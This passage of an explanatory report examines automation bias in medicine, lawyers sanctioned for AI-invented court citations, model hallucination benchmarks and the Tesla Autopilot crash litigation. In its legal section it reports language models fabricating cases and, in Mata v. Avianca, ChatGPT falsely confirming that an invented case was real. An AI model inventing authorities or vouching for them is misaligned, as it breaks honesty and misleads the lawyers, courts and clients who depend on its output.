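|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience helped when a suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time in those cases.

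Smaller studies found similar results. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training. The odds of automation bias were about one-eleventh as high among the more advanced trainees, an effect so large that it needs confirmation in a bigger group.

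Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked clinicians to assess children's records with and without a tool that highlights signs of autism. When the tool was wrong, clinicians still in medical training got none of the cases right, while those who had completed it got 66.67% right. The published percentages imply that these results come from only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians. None of the participants had formal education in AI. Leroy and colleagues recommend pairing the tool with AI literacy training, but their study did not test such training.

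These findings matter for how providers and hospitals divide the work, because a short course cannot replace years of reading mammograms. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. If the problem is partly how people take advice in general, teaching doctors how LLMs work may address only some of it.

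Doctors' skills may also fade as they use the tool. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the decline is real, a hospital that trains its doctors once and then gives them AI every day cannot count on them to stay as good at catching the AI's errors.

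### Changing what the doctor sees

A trial of a different interface comes closest to comparing training alone with training plus a change in the product. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Participants needed at least ten hours of structured LLM training, according to DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials.

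Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two cues. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set expectations. The second showed a rating of the recommendation for each case, as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three LLMs of different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

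All of these doctors had training, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from their courses. The traffic light also shows doctors which recommendations to doubt, which a general course cannot do. A provider could build the same kind of check into the note summariser, so that doctors spend their time on the doubtful entries.

The result may not carry over fully to errors that arise naturally, because the researchers planted the errors in this trial. Other LLMs may spot a deliberate alteration more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves. If all three raters share the model's mistake, the light will be green and the doctor will have even less reason to check. The researchers also tested the two cues together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

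Showing sources is the more common remedy, and one of the safer designs suggested for the hospital's summariser. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that it can backfire. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answers. They gave 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the doctors answered alone, saw CORA's answer with its passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer.

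CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 doctors improved. But in 48 decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions (92%) when they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

These last figures are imprecise because they rest on so few decisions; the 35% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so a doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have been readier to see support in a passage. It is still reasonable for a doctor to trust a source that seems to confirm the advice, but a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer.

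The kind of link the summariser provides therefore matters. If the false entry for a blood thinner links to a note that reads "discussed a blood thinner, patient declined", the doctor may see the drug's name and look no further. A link to the prescribing record would be more useful because it can show whether anyone prescribed the drug.

Other evidence on sources and explanations is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which clickable sources helped users follow correct suggestions and resist incorrect ones, while explanations increased trust in both. It also cites evidence that users rely less on wrong answers when the AI expresses uncertainty, though the effect depends on the wording. Other changes to the interface have reduced over-reliance, but often made the interface harder to use and users less satisfied. Explanations have generally not worked well for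 clinicians. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised study from 2023 in which biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and standard explanations did not prevent this.

The difficulty of checking AI output may explain some of these differences. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more to output as it becomes harder to verify.

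### More demanding training

Supporters of training can reply that a general course on LLMs is the wrong kind of training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors practice on cases with deliberately wrong AI advice, make their own assessment before they look at the AI's, actively search for contradictions, and pause whenever the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. Medical schools have begun to try such exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with a web application that included an AI chatbot.

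These methods seem more likely to work than a lecture alone, because doctors practise the skill they need. But CORA's users also answered each question before seeing its advice, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. A first assessment also takes time. If the hospital's doctors had to read the whole file before opening the summary, they would catch more errors but have little need for the summary.

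Training that makes doctors more suspicious can also do harm, so a useful course has to teach them which advice to reject. In CORA's trial there were 219 decisions in which either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them (78%), and a doctor who followed it every time would have ended up with more correct answers than the participants did.

To measure a course's effect directly, researchers could randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then give both groups the same cases with the same planted errors. The trial would need to be fairly large. The traffic light trial, with 72 doctors, could measure the light's effect only to within about six points either way, and narrowing that to three points would take roughly four times as many doctors. Researchers could also add the interface change for half of each group, to find out whether the course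 still helps once the product is better.

### From written cases to patients

All the LLM trials described here used written cases or exam questions. Doctors could not examine a patient or order a test and wait for the result, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They also faced far more errors than a good tool makes. In the Lahore experiment with planted errors, half of the recommendations shown to the affected group were wrong. In the mammography study, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong. Frequent errors might make doctors more alert, in which case the trials understate the problem. But real patients give doctors more information and more reason to be careful, which would make the trials overstate it.

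The samples are also small, and the trials with AI-trained doctors all took place in Pakistan. Those trials measured scores on a marking scheme, so a loss of 14 points does not show how many patients would be injured. Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to notice.

The earlier calculations for the hospital assumed that trained doctors catch nine in ten false drugs. CORA's users resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 decisions, or about 65%. At that rate, about five false drugs a week would get past the hospital's doctors instead of one or two. Comparing a drug list with a file is simpler than diagnosing a rash, so the hospital's doctors might well do better, at least when they open the file. The hospital should measure its own rate before it relies on either number.

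Studies with real patients show that doctors and AI can work well together. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women in which AI-supported mammogram reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, and the number of cancers that appeared between screenings did not rise. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

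In both trials, the software marked a specific spot that the doctor could inspect in seconds. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped more there than in open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the other evidence and gives providers a practical aim.

Even in image reading, doctors can miss what the software misses. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, the AI failed to mark some cancers. The readers detected a median of 71% of those cancers without the AI, but only 39% with it. The hospital's summariser could cause a similar error by leaving out a drug that the patient takes. A doctor who checks each listed drug against the file would not notice the omission.

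Some failures are invisible to any individual doctor, however well trained. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor sees one alert at a time and cannot work out these rates from memory, but the provider or a large hospital can calculate them from the records.

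### The dispute over who should answer for generative AI

The exemption removes a provider's duties under device law, but it does not protect a doctor who relies on the software. Sánchez points out that the doctor may face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have played a part, and the doctors' regulator has received complaints about misuse of AI.

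In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the kind that composes text or images, including how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. When American doctors use LLMs today, their own checking is therefore often the main safeguard.

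It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing hospitals and other health care organisations urged the agency to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the sepsis model supports their argument. Hospitals still have a role, since they decide how many cases each doctor has to check and can compare the tool's output with their own patients' results.

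The FDA's paper proposes stricter oversight the more independently a tool acts and the more harm its errors could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that tools for patients may also need stronger controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors. The studies of medical experience make that difference plausible, but even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Before the FDA relaxes its review of a tool because doctors will use it, the agency could ask the provider how many of the tool's errors doctors catch.

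## Lawyers and invented court citations

Lawyers can check AI output more easily than doctors can, because a citation refers to a public document and anyone who looks up an invented case won't find it. Courts therefore hold lawyers responsible for every citation they file, whatever software produced it. Many law firms have responded with training and checking policies, but in 2026 two prominent American firms that had both of these safeguards still filed invented citations.

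### How a model comes to invent a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Citations are easy to imitate because they follow a strict pattern: the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. If a lawyer asks for a case on a narrow point and the model has not learned a suitable one, it can still fill in each part with plausible names and numbers. It cannot look up cases unless the provider has connected it to a search tool or a database.

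Retrieving real documents before answering helps, but it does not stop legal research tools from hallucinating. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that do this.

A model could instead say that it knows of no such case, but the usual tests give providers little reason to build one that does. Suppose two models face 100 questions that neither can answer. One declines them all, and the other guesses and gets five right by luck. A test that counts only correct answers ranks the guesser higher. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AA-Omniscience* that tests should also measure whether a model abstains when it does not know the answer.

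### Why the lawyer answers for it

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injured knee. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the brief cited decisions that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers $5,000, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026).

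Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Judge Castel's remark, made in applying Rule 11 of the federal court rules, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Under that rule, whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The certification applies however the lawyer came by the filing's contents.

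Later judges have applied the principle strictly. In February 2026 the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers for one client had broken the rule by signing filings that cited fabricated authorities, though it based the sanctions on each lawyer's role and released one from any further penalty. In December the Nebraska Supreme Court considered the case of a lawyer who could not explain two fictitious citations in her brief and denied that AI had written that part. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not determine where the citations came from, and reiterated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

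The rules of professional conduct also make lawyers responsible for checking AI output. The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation whose model rules most states follow in some form, addressed generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, a competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers should set clear policies and ensure their staff are trained. The opinion is advisory, but state bars have taken similar positions. The Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), for example, counts understanding a technology's risks as part of competence.

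In June 2025 the English High Court went further in *Ayinde v Haringey*, concluding that guidance to lawyers was not enough on its own. The judges heard the case together with another in which 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. They said that heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise), managing partners and regulators had to take practical measures to make sure every lawyer understood the duty, and that judges in future cases would ask whether those leaders had done so. The court made training a responsibility of the deployer's management, in addition to the individual lawyer's duty to check.

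### The count of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it misses any fake citation that nobody noticed.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly number has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, though the latest figures will probably rise a little. A legal software vendor's blog (Vaquill, 2026) gave the total as 2,184 on 10 October. The database has since gained 150 cases, more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions seem to be older cases that were found late.

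Britain may not share the decline. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a separate search of published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The instructions in *Ayinde* were more than a year old by then.

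Charlotin credits the worldwide decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, changes by providers produced a decline that years of warnings had not. The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but in Willison (2025) he called that hope naive. However, lawyers were also using AI much more, so the count might have risen faster without the warnings. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

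Hicks points out that most of the cases in the database involve people who represented themselves. A court can penalise them too, but they have no firm to train them and often no access to a paid legal database. A training duty for law firms does nothing for these people, while a better model helps them as much as it helps a lawyer.

### Two firms that had trained their lawyers

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion with fabricated citations and misquoted authorities. In its letter to the court, described in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm said it required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and that it tracked and verified completion. The modules included repeated warnings about invented cases and the instruction to "trust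 nothing and verify everything".

Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy, and that the standard review before filing also missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Earlier in the year, Boies Schiller had apologised in another case because its lawyers had missed hallucinated content from a colleague at a different firm. The lawyers who prepared the motion had every reason to know about the risk, so a third training module on hallucination would probably have added little. A check that the software ran before anyone could file might have stopped the motion.

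The second firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, is among the most prominent in Delaware. In January 2026 it filed a brief for the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. The brief contained fabricated quotations and false descriptions of what courts had decided in real cases. The firm filed a correction the day after the other side pointed this out. The judge's order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), notes that the correction removed quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place.

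Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to draft and condense arguments. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. Firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. Rollo had taken several courses and helped run the firm's own.

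Delaware's court rules make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. The judge, Lori Will, had ordered the firm to describe its policies, training and safeguards. In November she accepted these as exceptional circumstances and did not hold the firm responsible. Rollo had to pay $2,500 himself. Because he had already completed so many courses, she did not order him to take another.

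The training did not prevent the error, but it changed who was held responsible for it. There is a good argument for treating the firm this way, since a firm that gains nothing from training has less reason to provide it. The danger is that firms will produce whatever protects them, and courses and written policies are easier to document than careful checking. ComplexDiscovery describes a 2026 appeal in which a firm referred to an AI policy that the court never saw. In a separate opinion, Judge Glickman wrote that supervising lawyers may be accountable "if training and oversight have been neglected".

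Other courts have divided the penalty differently. Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* that a New York court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm together. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm. Such an order makes sense for someone who did not know the risk, but it would have been pointless for Rollo.

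Both cases show that a trained lawyer at a well-resourced firm can still skip the check. They don't prove that training is useless, because trained lawyers may have caught hundreds of invented cases before filing, and no court would hear of those. As in the medical trials, there is no untrained group for comparison.

### The case for the duty

The argument for this duty is stronger for lawyers than for hospital clinicians. A lawyer can look up a citation in about a minute, without having to assess a patient or act in an emergency. She signs the filing and can delete anything she cannot confirm. Her client pays her for this care and usually cannot check the law himself. If courts excused her because a chatbot had made the mistake, every careless lawyer would have the same excuse, and the other side would have to pay someone to find out which cases were real.

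Some of that burden already falls on the opposing lawyer. In the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the court also considered why the plaintiff's lawyer had not checked the citations in the defendant's brief. He said he had thought it unnecessary because he had the winning argument.

The minute per citation is only enough to check that the case exists. For a brief with 30 citations, that check takes half an hour. Reading the relevant part of each decision, at ten minutes each, takes five hours, and only reading would have exposed the false descriptions in *Leiske*. Before AI, a lawyer normally did this reading while writing, since she had to find a case before she could cite it. A chatbot produces a finished draft first, so the reading becomes an extra job that a busy lawyer can put off or hand to a paralegal.

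Lawyers may not be free to avoid AI tools. Steptoe reports that a British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers who decline to use AI at all could be liable.

None of these points releases the lawyer from responsibility. If a tool saves her ten hours of drafting, she has time for five hours of reading, and a client would rightly be angry if she skipped it.

### Whether the duty excuses the provider

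Sanctions against lawyers give very little information about the chatbot's provider, and even a long list of them is no evidence that the lawyers' tools were acceptable. Rule 11 applies to lawyers, their firms and the parties to a case. The provider is not before the court, and the judge has no reason to ask whether it could have built a better chatbot.

Anyone who wanted the provider to pay would have to bring a separate claim, which would face obstacles. Invented citations usually cause only financial loss, which product liability law mostly doesn't cover. The provider would also argue that the lawyer's failure to check was the real cause. If Congress passed the RISE Act, developers who met its conditions would have immunity whenever the user was a lawyer serving a client.

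Contracts also limit what users can recover from providers. In its 2024 terms for individual users outside Europe, OpenAI told them to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. It also capped its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A lawyer who paid $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, about a twentieth of the fine in *Mata*, and would have borne nearly all of the cost. The client and the opposing party never agreed to the cap, but they would still need a legal ground for suing a company they had no dealings with.

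The lawyer's duty does not excuse the provider in principle, though the provider may face little risk of liability. As with the hospital's summariser, whether the provider should be excused depends on whether a safer design was available.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions in several fields, including law. Its hallucination rate is the percentage of the questions a model did not answer correctly for which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. On the version of the test described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50% in late October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59% in November.

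Differences this large suggest that the rate is partly a design choice. OpenAI has itself changed it a great deal. Its GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for the model before it, and answered slightly more questions correctly, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. (The 59% for its successor does not prove a relapse, because the firm removed some easy questions from the test in between.)

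A low rate has a price, and the published scores show roughly what it is. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with their hallucination rates, these scores imply approximately the following results per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
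| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

A lawyer who switched from Opus to Carbon would get about 12 or 13 fewer wrong answers, but also six or seven fewer right ones and many more blanks. That seems better for citations, since a blank only means she has to search for a case herself, and citing a false one can get her sanctioned. Someone brainstorming arguments might prefer the guesses. The models differ in how much they can recall correctly as well as in how readily they abstain, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

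The hallucination rate can mislead when taken alone, because a model can reach a very low rate by declining to answer nearly everything. In an earlier round of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Argon's low rate is more convincing, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows that it equalled GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index. But the low rate helped to raise Argon's overall score, so the tie does not rule out that abstaining hurt its performance elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above all the Gemini 4 models overall, so a firm that bought the highest-ranked model might well get one that guesses more.

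The test also differs from legal work. It measures recall of facts, whereas a lawyer may use a model with a search tool, ask it for a whole brief, and press it to find support for a weak argument. The overall rates are not specific to law, and they do not cover the error in *Leiske*, where the cases existed but the descriptions were false.

The date of sale also matters in an American claim. Google's two models appeared in autumn 2026, at first only for selected users, so they are not evidence that OpenAI could have built a more cautious ChatGPT in time for *Mata*. They are much better evidence against a provider that sells law firms a model with a high guessing rate in 2027.

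### A check that software can run

To catch invented cases, a provider can have its software look up every citation before the user sees the draft. This does not require a model that can detect its own errors. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, already offers free tools that check citations against court records. The best argument for the lawyer's duty to check is that checking takes a minute. That argument applies to the provider too, because a program can usually do the check faster, and will do it even on the night before a deadline.

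A general chatbot needs to run the check only when a citation appears, so a provider's objection that few users write briefs is weak. The provider can also object that no database contains every decision. A missing record therefore does not prove that a case is fake, so the software should mark the citation as "not found" and leave the lawyer to look for it elsewhere.

This would spare lawyers most of the half-hour check and also protect people without a lawyer. Lawyers would still need the five hours of reading, because a database can confirm that a case exists but not that it supports the argument. Training is a sensible way to prepare them for that reading.

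## Driver assistance and the Boeing 737 MAX

A driver or pilot who has to correct a machine may have only seconds, whereas a lawyer can look up every case before filing. Tesla sold Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, to ordinary car owners and told them to supervise it, but gave them no training. Boeing relied on airline crews to overcome a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software, but left the software out of their manuals. After fatal crashes, both companies said the person at the controls could have prevented them.

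### What Autopilot required of the driver

Autopilot combined Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Engineers class it as a Level 2 system, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains fully responsible. Private owners have no employer to train them, so any training would have had to come from Tesla.

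The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes how this worked in a 2019 Model S. The driver had to switch Autosteer on from the touchscreen while parked. Each time he used it afterwards, the car displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual, also on the touchscreen, restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", but the car let drivers use it on other roads too.

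The car checked attention by sensing whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. If he ignored enough alerts, he got a "strikeout" and lost Autosteer for the rest of the drive. But a driver can hold the wheel while looking at the floor. A camera pointed at his face would come closer to measuring attention, but only four cars on the market had one at the time, according to Tesla's later motion for a new trial (2025).

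### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limits its cruise control to 45 mph on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, which stopped the cruise control from braking but left Autosteer on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

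McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car. He had learned to get Autosteer back after a strikeout by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. On this trip he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have caused another strikeout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

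McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds away at 62 mph, and that only his own inattention kept him from stopping. The car's systems detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but the car did not brake or sound an alarm.

Autopilot shut off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was 150 feet from the Chevrolet. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 315 feet to stop from the car's speed, so the alert came too late for even a driver watching the screen to prevent the crash. McGee was looking at the floor. The previous alert, a warning that the cruise control would not brake, had come 66 seconds before the crash, when the car was more than a mile away.

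### What the jury heard and decided

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in the federal court in Miami. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their manufacturing defect claim but let their claims about design and warnings go to trial. They had argued that mistakes in AI software might count as a manufacturing defect, but they had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the design Tesla intended.

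The plaintiffs claimed that the design was defective because Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and the car neither braked nor sounded an alarm for obstacles it had detected. On the first point, they could cite Cadillac's Super Cruise as a feasible alternative, since it already worked only on mapped roads. One of their experts, Alan Moore, also suggested shutting Autosteer off for a week after three strikeouts and giving the driver a short training session after each strikeout. McGee would have received that training 23 times, each time just after the behavior it addressed.

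Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers of the obvious danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether drivers would know that they could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he testified that he thought of the system as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. A course that only told drivers to stay responsible would have taught him nothing new.

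Bloom also found that the on-screen messages were more like instructions than warnings, because they told drivers what to do without mentioning the risk of injury or death. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee had never opened it. In Florida, someone who has not read a warning usually cannot challenge its wording, but he can challenge its placement if the maker put it where he was unlikely to find it. The plaintiffs' expert said the electronic manual was hard to access.

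On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share was much larger than the 5% that the meat grinder's manufacturer bore in Liriano's case. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's part of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Under Article 13 of the EU's product liability directive, Tesla would have owed the bystanders the full $129 million in compensation.

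Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court, which now had the case, to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

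In 2023, however, the jury in the first trial over an Autopilot death cleared Tesla. The company had argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune, 2023). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* notes that the Miami trial was the first in which the victim was a third party. Blaming the driver is a weaker answer to a bystander, who never agreed to supervise the system.

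### Tesla's reply

The strongest argument in Tesla's motion for a new trial concerns the brakes. Tesla argued that in 2019 emergency braking systems reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that none of the top-rated cars it tested could have avoided this crash. The software that detected the parked Chevrolet was collecting data for future features and had no control over the brakes. If Tesla had connected it, the car might have braked for things that were not there and been hit from behind. The driver was also pressing the accelerator. A similar fact has since come up in Texas, where a driver crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

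Tesla defended not restricting Autopilot to certain roads by saying that over 70 models offered driver assistance and only the Cadillac had such a restriction. The Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so it needed a map of the places where that was safe. Tesla's system followed lane markings, and blocking it on other roads would have taken a useful aid away from careful drivers. This is a reasonable objection to blocking it, but the manual told drivers not to use Autosteer on ordinary roads. If Autosteer was useful there, it is hard to see why Tesla gave that instruction. If it was dangerous there, a line in the manual was a weak way to prevent its use, and under comment l it was not enough if Tesla could reasonably have blocked it.

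Tesla's answer on driver monitoring is the weakest. It argued that McGee was in control because the car had sensed his hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. But he spent part of that time groping for a phone, so the check did not measure what it was meant to measure. If a camera had sounded a chime after he had looked down for three seconds, McGee would have had room to stop, provided that he began looking down at least six and a half seconds before the impact and obeyed the chime.

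That last condition is uncertain, since he had ignored many chimes. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But the company had a record of this driver's 23 strikeouts, and it could have locked him out of Autosteer for a week without restricting careful owners.

### The recall and the name

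In 2017, two years before McGee's crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that six carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot order changes, and Tesla, one of the six, did not respond.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, which can seek recalls, found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and firm control of the car encouraged drivers to trust it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to address this with a software update. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended use of the system for drivers who repeatedly failed to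 pay attention. It did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert in Miami, thought the suspension rule would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash.

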